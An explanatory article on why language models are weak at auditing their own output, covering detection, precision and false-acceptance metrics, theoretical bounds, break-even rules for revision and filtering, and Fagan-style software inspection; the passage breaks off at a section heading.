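# Why language models are poor critics of their own work, and when they should audit it

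## What self-critique is and how its shortfall is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a passage will continue. Self-critique means giving such a model its own output and asking it to find the errors. It is attractive because it needs no second model or human reviewer. But models often miss errors in their own output that they catch when the same text comes from someone else. This shortfall is hard to measure because papers use one name for several different failures and disagree on which mistake to call a "false positive".

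### How a model writes, and what it reads when it checks

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that might follow the text so far, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. According to *Chat templates*, a programmers' guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, all such models "continue a sequence of tokens", whether or not their developers trained them for chat. In a chat, software uses a template to wrap each message in markers that give its role. Hugging Face lists three common roles: user for the person's messages, assistant for the model's, and system for standing directions at the start. A message together with its markers is called a turn.

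A model therefore cannot delete a wrong token. The token stays in the text the model continues from, and the model can correct it only by writing more. This can make a review contradict itself. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models judge short hardware designs written in Verilog, giving the verdict first and the reason afterwards. In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict, worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. When Mahmud put the reason before the verdict and told the models to trace the logic step by step, all 15 responses were correct.

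A language model's input indicates who wrote a passage mainly through the header that marks each turn. A sentence the model wrote and the same sentence pasted in by a user consist of the same tokens under different headers. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) builds an experiment on this. In its illustration, the question is 1 + 1, and the wrong answer "3" appears either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message. The model leaves the error uncorrected in its own turn but corrects it at some length in the user's message.

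### Detecting, locating and correcting

Asking a model to check its work and fix it combines three jobs: detecting that there is an error, locating it, and correcting it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures them separately. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%, yet both corrected their wrong answers 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a DeepSeek model that was stronger at the task. A model can evidently correct a wrong answer without first detecting that it is wrong.

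Earlier models seem to have struggled more with finding mistakes than with correcting them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first logical mistake in each. They then asked five models to identify that step. GPT-4 did best, but was right only 52.87% of the time. These were simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on them. When the researchers supplied the mistake's location, performance rose on all five tasks. However, four of the five models were checking PaLM 2's work rather than their own, so the result concerns finding mistakes in general.

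Detecting bugs is less useful than it looks if the reviewer can't locate them. A reviewer that rejects most designs will flag most of the buggy ones, but an engineer can do little with a warning that points to the wrong line. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the reviewers in Mahmud's study, labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but named the actual defect in only 41%.

### Three remedies

A self-audit is a model's check of its own output. The model can do it while still writing, in a later turn, or in a new session. A fresh-session review is a self-audit in a new session that does not contain the exchange in which the model produced the work.

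A separate critic is a different model, or one trained specially to review. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early example, CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained on human ratings of critiques to find faults in code written by ChatGPT.

Another approach is multi-pass generation, in which the model attempts the task several times and a procedure then chooses one attempt, takes a vote or merges them. Choosing still requires a judge, and if the judge is the model that wrote the attempts, the selection has the same weaknesses as self-audit.

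### Three shortfalls that share a name

A model may be worse at judging answers than at producing them, even though recognising a good answer is usually easier than composing one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, sampled several answers from a model, scored one at random, then had the same model pick the best of the batch and scored its pick. In 54 of 56 experiments, the pick was not significantly better than the random draw. Sometimes it was far worse; on trivia questions, for example, LLaMA-2 7B scored 37.1% with random draws and 20.2% with its own picks. Picking cannot help on a question where every candidate is right or every candidate is wrong, so a lack of improvement is weaker evidence of poor judgement than an actual loss.

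Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, look at individual questions instead, measuring how often a model prefers the worse of two responses to a question it can answer correctly. The rate was 14% to 37%, depending on the model. Random guessing would give 50%, so at the upper end a good part of the model's ability to solve the problem does not carry over into the comparison. When the prompt included the correct answer, judging accuracy rose to about 95% for every model.

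A separate problem arises if a model judges its own work less accurately than it would judge the same work from someone else. A low score for critiquing its own output cannot establish this, because the model might do equally badly on anyone's. Testing for it requires keeping the text fixed while changing the apparent author, as Tsui does. Tsui measures the self-correction blind spot, which is the proportional drop in a model's success at correcting an error when the error is in its own turn instead of the user's.

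Finally, a model may gain little from filtering its own answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared the accuracy of the answers a checker accepted with the accuracy of all the answers. They call the difference verifier gain. Across nine benchmarks, the gain was smallest when models checked themselves. This could be because models are biased towards their own reasoning, or because they leave few errors to filter out. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models, so these models had presumably corrected some of their errors before the answers were filtered. A model that is already right on 98 questions out of 100 can gain at most two points, however well it judges.

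### Recall, precision and the two meanings of "false positive"

When a reviewer returns a list of defects, recall is the share of real defects that appear on the list, and precision is the share of listed defects that are real. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, ran two models on 50 real pull requests (proposed changes to a program) for which people had compiled a list of 136 genuine issues. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 172 defects, of which 56 matched, giving a precision of 32.6%, a recall of 41.2% and an F1 of 36.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 85, of which 30 matched. Its precision was slightly higher at 35.3%, but its recall was only 22.1% and its F1 was 27.1%. Longer lists catch more genuine issues but also contain more spurious ones. McAleese and colleagues found the same trade-off in their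 critics. The chance of catching a given bug rose with the number of claims in the critique, but so did the number of invented bugs and nitpicks.

Other checkers only accept or reject. They can err by passing a wrong output as right (a false acceptance) or by reporting a defect where there is none (a false alarm). In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its checker accepts 63 of the right answers and 12 of the 30 wrong ones.

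| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is 12 out of 30 wrong answers, or 40%. The false alarm rate is 7 out of 70 right answers, or 10%. Of the 75 accepted answers, 63 are right, which is 84%, compared with 70% before filtering. Filtering also leaves 25 questions without an answer, including 7 that had been answered correctly.

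If each rejection is treated as a defect report, recall is 18 out of 30 (60%), precision is 18 out of 25 (72%), and F1 is about 65%. It is equally valid to count acceptances as the "positive" result, which gives the same checker on the same answers a precision of 84%, a recall of 90% and an F1 of about 87%.

The meaning of "false positive" reverses in the same way. Lu and colleagues use it for wrong answers that the checker accepts, so the invented checker has a false positive rate of 40%. Mahmud treats "buggy" as the positive class, so a false positive is correct code that the checker rejects, and the rate would be 10%. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a test of automated code review, a false positive is an invalid review comment, and some tools averaged more than seven per pull request. Readers therefore need to know what a paper counts as positive to interpret its false positive rate. Mahmud avoids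 this ambiguity by reporting false acceptance and false rejection separately.

Both numbers are necessary because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. In Mahmud's study, GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the buggy designs, which by itself would put it among the best reviewers, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. With half of the designs buggy, its "buggy" verdicts were right only about 63% of the time.

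### The comparison of 2022

Much of this thinking goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, OpenAI researchers trained models of five levels of capability to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. The same models also learned to detect whether a summary had a flaw, describe the flaw, judge whether a critique was valid, and write an improved summary. Because each model learned all these tasks together, a difference in its performance between writing and critiquing could not come from comparing a strong model's writing with a weaker model's critiques.

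The difficulty is that writing a summary and finding a flaw in one do not naturally come with the same score. Saunders and colleagues solved this by turning judgement into a way of selecting answers:

- Generation (G) is the average quality of a single answer.
- Discrimination (D) is the quality of the better of two answers, going by the model's own estimate of the probability that each has a flaw.
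- Critique (C) is also the quality of the better of two, but here the model writes a critique of each answer, a human decides how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the milder criticism wins.

All three now measure the quality of an answer. In head-to-head comparisons with a single sample, G wins half the time by definition, and even a perfect choice between two answers wins at most 75%. Each gap is the second ability minus the first, so the GD gap is D minus G, the GC gap is C minus G, and the CD gap is D minus C.

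The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model could not do the task at all, so the models could improve on their first answers by judging them. A positive CD gap means that the model's yes-or-no score reflects information about quality that its written critiques leave out. This gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a puzzle about making a logical formula true, but negative for six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. The researchers saw no clear sign that it closes as models get larger.

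C was measured with help that D lacked. A human (or, on the puzzles, a program with access to the truth) threw out the invalid critiques, so a model could benefit from a lucky guess. Saunders and colleagues suspected that this explains the negative gaps. For the summaries, the truth was decided by human labelers, who could miss flaws. When other labelers had written summaries with a deliberate flaw, the reviewers found it 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with model-written critiques.

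The results of Saunders and colleagues are also in tension with those of Jiang and colleagues, who found that a model gains almost nothing by choosing among its own answers. The most likely reason is training, though this is a guess because the tasks also differ. Saunders and colleagues trained their models to judge, using human-written critiques or, on the puzzles, answers from a program. Jiang and colleagues used existing models without further training and gave them a few examples in the prompt.

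### Injected errors and a model's own

An injected error is a mistake that experimenters place in a text. This is convenient because they know where the mistake is. Contractors working for McAleese and colleagues added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so that anyone rating a critique later could tell whether it had found the bug.

Tsui has another reason for using injected errors. A model that leaves its own error uncorrected may be unable to recognise it, or may be able to but fail to do so. If the model corrects an injected error in the user's message but leaves the identical error in its own turn, we can rule out lack of knowledge. Errors the model made itself do not separate the two explanations. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from outside. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. We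 cannot tell how many of the rest the models were unable to recognise, and the test included only errors they had already failed to correct once.

Tests with injected errors tend to overstate how many real mistakes an audit will catch. Mahmud paired each of 42 hardware designs with a real bug from a model's failed attempt and an injected bug made by a single automatic edit. The 12 reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the injected bug in only 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that an injected bug such as a swapped operator is a single visible oddity, whereas a model's bug sits in code generated to look right. The real bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which were not among the reviewers, so the study cannot show whether reviewing one's own work makes a difference.

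The difference was larger for database queries. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports that checks by a judge model withheld 70% to 90% of planted errors, while the complete scoring system withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself. The first figure overstates how well the checks detect errors, because the system already withheld a third to two-fifths of the same answers before the errors were planted. Kumar and colleagues found the largest fall, from an F1 of 0.847 on injected bugs to 0.066 on real pull requests, but their comparison is the least controlled. The real changes had a median of 117 lines, compared with 5 for the injected ones, and the researchers derived the list of real bugs automatically from the fixes. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall is due to the bugs themselves.

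Injected errors can be hard to find, depending on who injects them and with what instructions. McAleese and colleagues asked their contractors to check that an AI critic missed each new bug in at least one of three tries. The resulting bugs were more severe, and harder for people to spot, than the ones annotators had found in ChatGPT's ordinary output, though that comparison leaves out ordinary bugs that nobody had spotted.

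Natural errors have their own drawback, because someone has to establish that they are errors. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) introduced a benchmark of mistakes that models actually made, limited to tasks where people can judge objectively whether a response is wrong. Without a reliable way to judge, correct work can be labeled as wrong, as happened in Mahmud's data. Six of the original 120 "buggy" designs turned out to work correctly and to fail their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs that the reviewers had supposedly missed.

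## Theory: when checking should be easier and when an audit helps

### Checking a puzzle and checking a fact

Many answers are easier to check than to find. Solving a Sudoku can mean trying many combinations of digits, but checking a finished grid only means confirming that the clues are intact and that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. The same is true of 3-SAT, the logic puzzle that Saunders and colleagues used. The solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds, while a checker can test the clauses one at a time. If a model's own work is also easier to check than to produce, the model should be able to catch errors that it could not avoid making.

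Computer scientists describe the asymmetry with two classes of problem. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT and generalised Sudoku (with grids of any size) are among the hardest problems in NP, in that a polynomial-time method for either would yield one for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, so it is still a conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, that solving these puzzles is fundamentally harder than checking their solutions.

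The theory also describes how effort grows with puzzle size, but the puzzles used to test language models are small. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), models wrote out their reasoning both when solving 288 four-by-four Sudokus and when checking their answers. Some models raised their accuracy by 50% to 300% through their own checks, a larger improvement than on mathematics. Others did not improve, although most models could improve on school mathematics, where checking is less obviously easier than solving. The paper explains that most models' training data probably included checks of mathematics but not of Sudoku. Even an easy check takes some reasoning, and a weak model may get it wrong.

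A model may also fail to use a shortcut that exists. Matrix multiplication has a well-known shortcut for checking, although Lu and colleagues treat it as a task without one. To test whether A times B equals C, one can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B again, and a wrong C passes each test with a probability of at most one half. A model that checks the product by recomputing it doesn't benefit from this shortcut.

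Facts are different because the answer has no structure to inspect. Checking someone's date of birth from memory seems to require knowing the date, as does answering the question in the first place. Lu and colleagues give this as the reason checking helped less on questions of general or specialist knowledge than on logic and mathematics.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, show that this is not quite right, because a model can recognise a fact before it can recall it. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. During training, they tested whether each model could produce the answer and whether it could tell the right answer from a plausible wrong one. Recognition consistently came first. With little exposure the models could do neither, with more they could recognise but not recall,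 and with enough most could do both. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash went through the same stages on real data. They could both recognise and recall S&P 500 closing prices for older dates than basketball scores, which fewer texts record, and never fully reached that stage on winning lottery numbers.

A self-audit of factual answers could therefore catch some errors, though probably fewer than these results suggest. The researchers supplied the wrong answers in these tests, whereas a self-audit has to catch wrong answers that were plausible enough for the model to write. A model at the middle stage also cannot recall the right answer, so it can withdraw a false claim but not correct it. A self-audit may also miss outdated facts. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models switched to the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct.

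### From generating to classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a more general link between generating and checking, which covers facts as well as puzzles. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors. They define a classification problem, "Is it valid?", in which half of the test items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this problem by accepting texts to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejecting the rest.

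The result is a lower bound on how often the model generates errors:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so each accepted error adds at least 1/|E| to the rate at which the model generates errors. The classifier rejects a valid text when the model gives it too little probability, and the missing probability must go to other texts. If the model is well calibrated, little of it can go to texts above the threshold, and if valid texts are few compared with errors, little can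 go to valid texts below the threshold. When both conditions hold, most of it must fall on errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake concerns only half of the test items.

Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percent. A model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones for people whose birthdays were absent from its training data. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

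The bound depends on three conditions. First, the training data must contain no errors. This assumption is unrealistic but harmless, since errors in the data would normally make the model worse. Second, valid responses must be rare compared with errors. Third, the model must be calibrated. This holds fairly well after pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text), because a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its training loss further. Later training, especially reinforcement learning, can break this condition.

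The inequality implies that a model that generates few errors must contain a good classifier, but a model with a good classifier can still generate many errors. So self-audit could work, but the inequality doesn't show that it does. The classifier in the proof is a threshold on probabilities, which is not the same as asking the model whether its answer is right. The proof also uses uniformly random errors, which are not much like the ones a model writes. The classifier accepts any error to which the model gives a probability above the threshold.

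Kalai and colleagues also give a reason why models may state things they could identify as doubtful. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the best policy. A model trained to do well on such tests is likely to answer even when its confidence is low. An audit with different instructions, such as withdrawing any answer that is less than 75% likely to be right, might then remove some errors. This works only if the model's confidence reflects its accuracy.

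### Errors that the writer and the checker share

An audit adds little if the checker fails on the same questions as the writer. Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, a preprint by an independent researcher, gives this idea a formal version. Let T be whether an answer is correct, G the answer, S the checker's score and Z a "blind spot", a type of question on which both writer and checker tend to fail. Brilliant assumes that, once we know the answer and the blind spot, the checker's score contains no further clue to whether the answer is right. It follows that

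I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The score cannot contain more information about correctness than the blind spot does. If the assumption holds for several checks jointly, the same ceiling applies to all of them together.

With the invented checker from the previous section, one acceptance raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 84%. If five checks erred independently and all accepted the answer, the chance would be about 99.3%. But if the checks shared all their errors, the last four would repeat the first verdict and the chance would stay at 84%. Someone who treated these five checks as independent would be far too confident in the answer.

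Brilliant also bounds the evidence from a single acceptance, which depends on how much more often the checker accepts right answers than wrong ones. One bit of evidence doubles the odds that an answer is right. If a checker accepts 99% of wrong answers, its acceptance provides at most 0.014 bits. At a false acceptance rate of 65%, the limit is about 0.62 bits. This part of the argument doesn't assume blind spots, and researchers can measure both acceptance rates directly.

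The blind-spot theorem is harder to apply. Its central assumption is that a checker learns nothing new from a second reading, which is a strong assumption because the checker can normally read the question as well as the answer. Someone could also define a blind spot after seeing the failures, to fit any pattern, so a real test would need failure types fixed in advance. Even then, the ceiling might be high enough to allow a very useful audit. Brilliant acknowledges all of this and does not claim that any particular system satisfies the assumption.

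The argument suggests that a fresh session removes errors that came from following the earlier reasoning, since that reasoning is no longer in the model's input. Errors that come from training remain because the model's weights stay the same. Brilliant therefore recommends fresh sessions only as a practical heuristic. The theorem does not apply to a proof checker or a program that runs the code, because these test correctness without relying on the model's judgment.

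### What a second computation can add

The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, gives a more general reason to doubt that self-audit can work. It states that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, summarizes this as "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data." A model that rereads its own answer receives no new data, so it may seem to have nothing to learn.

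However, the theorem doesn't account for limits on computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the example of an intercepted message in code. In the standard sense, the message already contains information about the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Anyone else can use that information only after someone decrypts the message. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and by that measure computation can create information.

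Language models have limited computation too, and they don't always use enough of it on the first attempt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably reaches the right answer, 1. Both models had the whole word in the prompt. An audit that made a model spell out the word could help in the same way, though this comparison doesn't test self-audit, because R1 had extra training.

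This reply gives a reason to doubt the assumption behind Brilliant's theorem, at least for some errors, but it doesn't refute the theorem itself. A second calculation can correct an arithmetic slip, because the model knows how to do the sum and won't necessarily make the same mistake again. But a second attempt can't supply a fact the model never learned, and a model that misread the question may well misread it again.

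The mix of errors therefore matters, and it seems to change as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of errors by DeepSeek, a stronger model. The paper proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, in problem setup or logic, which are harder to correct. The data fit this explanation, but the paper compares only a few models, so other differences between them could also explain the results.

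### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers a more precise account of how a model could improve without new data. It starts from the fact that computing the probability a model gives to a particular response is easy, but finding the response with the highest probability can be very hard, and is NP-hard in the worst case.

The difficulty comes from writing one token at a time. For example, a model might give A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 as its first token. After A, three endings are equally likely, so each complete response has a probability of 0.2. After B, one ending has a probability of 0.9, so that complete response has a probability of 0.36. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with A and misses the most likely response. Huang and colleagues prove that this method always finds the most likely response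 if that response has a probability above one half, but may miss it otherwise.

Sharpening is any process that shifts a model towards the responses it scores most highly itself. The simplest version is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can also train the model on the responses it keeps, so it produces similar ones on the first attempt. The score can be the model's confidence or its judgement of the response, but most of the theory uses the probability the model assigns to the whole response.

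How much sampling this takes depends on what Huang and colleagues call coverage. If the most likely response has a probability of 1 in 100, the model needs about 100 samples on average to produce it once. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample responses and look up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to coverage. Training that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes need fewer.

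The theory assumes, but does not prove, that the likeliest response is correct. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption with seven models on six tasks. Choosing the likeliest of 50 responses was often more accurate than taking the likeliest token at each step. On a mathematics benchmark, correct responses from one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, also tended to have higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. But when a model's likeliest answer is a common misconception, sharpening would make the model give that wrong answer more consistently.

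Sharpening may also help explain why Jiang and colleagues found almost no benefit when models picked among their own answers. They prompted the models to choose, while the main theory of sharpening uses probabilities that the model computes anyway. Those probabilities could contain information about answer quality that the model's stated choices leave out. The two papers used different models and comparisons, so this is only a possible explanation.

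### The break-even rule

Even an audit that finds many errors can lower accuracy, because it may also change right answers to wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the audit, c the repair rate and d the damage rate. The audit turns a share (1 − p)c of all answers from wrong to right, and a share pd from right to wrong. Accuracy therefore changes by

(1 − p)c − pd

This is positive when c is greater than p(c + d), or in other words when

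p < c/(c + d)

Suppose an audit repairs 20% of wrong answers and damages 5% of right ones. It then raises accuracy only if the model starts below 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. A model that starts at 70% gains 6 percentage points from repairs and loses 3.5 to damage, so it ends at 72.5%. A model that starts at 95% gains 1 point and loses 4.75, so it ends at 91.25%. The second model does worse under the same repair and damage rates because it has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to damage.

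Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same rule and credits Liu and Meng (2026) with finding it independently. To break even, an audit's repair rate must be 3 times its damage rate at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. At 95% accuracy, an audit that damages more than about 5.3% of right answers therefore lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error.

Published results often give only the accuracy before and after an audit, but these two figures can still limit how many right answers the audit could have made wrong. Reitich cites a test by Jie Huang and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its answers. Since only 9 answers were wrong at first, GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. Even if it changed only 8, it would have had to correct 8 of the 9 errors to break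 even.

The formula for the change in accuracy describes a finished test exactly, because it relies only on counting and assumes nothing about models. Using it to predict another test is riskier, because the repair and damage rates depend on the procedure and the set of questions. For example, when Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material written by another model, Mistral, Llama broke 100.

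Giving one model's worked solution to another had very different effects depending on the direction. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 scored 83.8% alone and 67.4% after seeing Mistral's solutions. Mistral went from 34.6% to 85.2% after seeing Llama's. The rates in this experiment were:

| | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
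| Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 114 of 419 (27.2%) | 59.2% | 83.8% |
| Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions | 263 of 327 (80.4%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) | 93.3% | 34.6% |

The same accounting applies even though these were not self-audits. The difference can't all be attributed to starting accuracy, because both rates also changed.

Low accuracy also doesn't guarantee that an audit will help. In another of Reitich's experiments, Qwen 2.5 chose between two answers that Llama 3.2 had written to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.0% overall. But on the 134 longest problems, with six or more sentences, it fell from 53.7% to 51.5%, even though Llama was least accurate on these. The estimated repair rate there was 4% and the damage rate was 7.5%, which puts the break-even point at about 35%. The loss was three answers, and Reitich chose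 to group the problems by number of sentences after trying six features, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result shows why a single pair of rates for a whole benchmark can mislead.

The "deeper errors" hypothesis, that stronger models make errors that are harder to repair, suggests a similar problem across models. If it holds, c falls as p rises. The threshold would then fall too, and a strong model might need a much lower damage rate for an audit to help than the simple example suggests.

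### Repeated rounds

Since one audit can help, it is tempting to run several. If the rates stay fixed, the accuracy after each round is

new p = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c = c + (1 − c − d)p

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which happens at p = c/(c + d). This is the same value as the break-even threshold. Each round multiplies the distance from it by (1 − c − d), which is 0.75 in the example with c = 0.20 and d = 0.05:

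| Rounds of audit | Starting at 70% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 91.25% |
| 2 | 74.4% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 86.3% |
| 10 | 79.4% | 80.8% |

Both models approach 80%. The weaker one improves and the stronger one gets worse until they are almost equally accurate.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive this result in different notation. They call the limit an "upper bound", which is true only for models that start below it. Using eight models and eight datasets, they estimated the two rates from one round of revision and predicted a curve that fitted five actual rounds well. When they artificially set Llama-3-8B's initial accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, the model's accuracy converged on the same final value each time.

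The experimental setup made constant rates more likely, because in each round the model saw only its latest answer and was asked the question again. In an ordinary conversation it would also see its earlier answers and reviews, which could make it more or less willing to change its answer. The theory also treats the average rates for a dataset as fixed, although questions differ. If the first round repairs the easy errors, the remaining ones should be harder and the repair rate should fall. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the DeepSeek model stopped improving after correcting 20% of its errors in the first round, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third round and reached 68% and 61%.

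If the damage rate is zero, any repair rate above zero gives a limit of 100%. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by using the known answers to stop revising as soon as a model was right. A perfect checker like this improves the outcome by protecting right answers, without making the model any better at correcting wrong ones. Such a checker is rarely available, but a reliable set of tests can come close for some programs.

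### Filtering instead of revising

A checker that only accepts or rejects cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one. Let a be the share of right answers that it accepts and f its false acceptance rate. Out of all answers, it accepts a share pa that are right and a share (1 − p)f that are wrong. The accuracy of the accepted answers is therefore pa/(pa + (1 − p)f), and verifier gain, the measure introduced by Lu and colleagues, is

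pa/(pa + (1 − p)f) − p

For the invented checker, p = 0.70, a = 0.90 and f = 0.40, so the gain is 84% minus 70%, or 14 points. If the false acceptance rate rises to 80%, the accuracy of the accepted answers falls to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.24), or 72.4%, and the gain shrinks to 2.4 points. If the false acceptance rate reaches 90%, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often and the gain is zero.

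As long as a is greater than f, the gain is positive at any accuracy between 0% and 100%, so there is no threshold like the one for revision. With the original checker, a model that is right 95% of the time would have 97.7% accuracy on its accepted answers. But the checker would reject 12.5% of all answers, and about three quarters of those would be right. The formula does not account for having to replace the rejected answers or do without them.

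One way to replace rejected answers is to keep sampling new answers until the checker accepts one. Lu and colleagues present verifier gain as the improvement from doing this without limit. This is exactly true only if the model is equally likely to answer every question correctly on each attempt. Suppose instead that a model gets the same 70 questions out of 100 right, and the other 30 wrong, nearly every time. After the first round of checks, 84% of the accepted answers are still correct. But if the model keeps retrying the rejected questions, the checker will eventually accept wrong answers to most of the 30 hard ones, and accuracy will end up close to 70% again. In that case, leaving a rejected question unanswered is better than trying again.

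## Records and trials of software inspection since Fagan

Whether an audit is worth running depends on how many errors it finds, how many false alarms it raises and how much effort it takes. For people, these figures go back to the 1970s, when software companies began counting the errors that reviewers caught. Most of the records cover teams reading a colleague's program, but a smaller set covers programmers reviewing their own work, the closest human counterpart to a model's self-audit.

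### How a Fagan inspection works

Michael Fagan developed the best-known inspection procedure at IBM and published it in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). In a Fagan inspection, a small team reads a finished piece of design or code to find errors. Work counts as finished when it meets the exit criteria for its stage of development. A design is ready for inspection when each of its statements corresponds to about 3 to 10 instructions of code, and code is ready when it first compiles without errors.

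A typical team has four members: a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. The moderator runs the inspection and should be a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project. A manual for IBM's customers, *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), divides the work into six steps:

1. Planning: the moderator schedules the inspection and distributes the material.
2. Overview: the designer explains the work to the team.
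3. Preparation: each member studies the material alone, together with a checklist and a ranking of the error types that recent inspections found most often.
4. Meeting: a reader paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. When someone recognises an error, the moderator records its type and severity and the reading continues.
5. Rework: the author corrects the errors.
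6. Follow-up: the moderator checks that the author has resolved every issue. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

The checklists contain narrow questions, such as whether the program stores values after calculating them (for designs) and whether each test uses the correct variable (for code). Fagan advised teams to build their own lists by inspecting a representative sample, sorting the errors by type and cause, and noting which clues revealed them.

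Inspection is slow. For operating systems and similar software, Fagan recommended that each person prepare at about 125 lines of code an hour and that the meeting cover about 150 lines an hour. He limited sessions to two hours because teams find fewer errors after that until they have done something else for a while. With four people, the whole process takes 90 to 100 person-hours, enough at Fagan's rates for roughly a thousand lines of design.

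In an inspection, the author attends, explains the work and repairs it, but does not run the meeting, choose the reviewers or approve the repairs. Under the IBM manual, someone else also reads the work aloud, "so that the developer's interpretation cannot inadvertently cover up an error". These rules deliberately departed from the walk-through, a less formal review in which the author usually invited the reviewers and led the discussion. If one person has designed, coded and tested a program, two other programmers take the roles of coder and tester under Fagan's rules. Managers may not use the results to appraise programmers, since the error counts are meant to help the author improve.

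Nobody may look for solutions during an inspection meeting, beyond noting an obvious one. Fagan (2002) reports in *A History of Software Inspections* that giving teams even one aim besides finding defects made them significantly worse at finding them. He gives no figures for this, so it is hard to tell how much the rule matters.

### What the company records show

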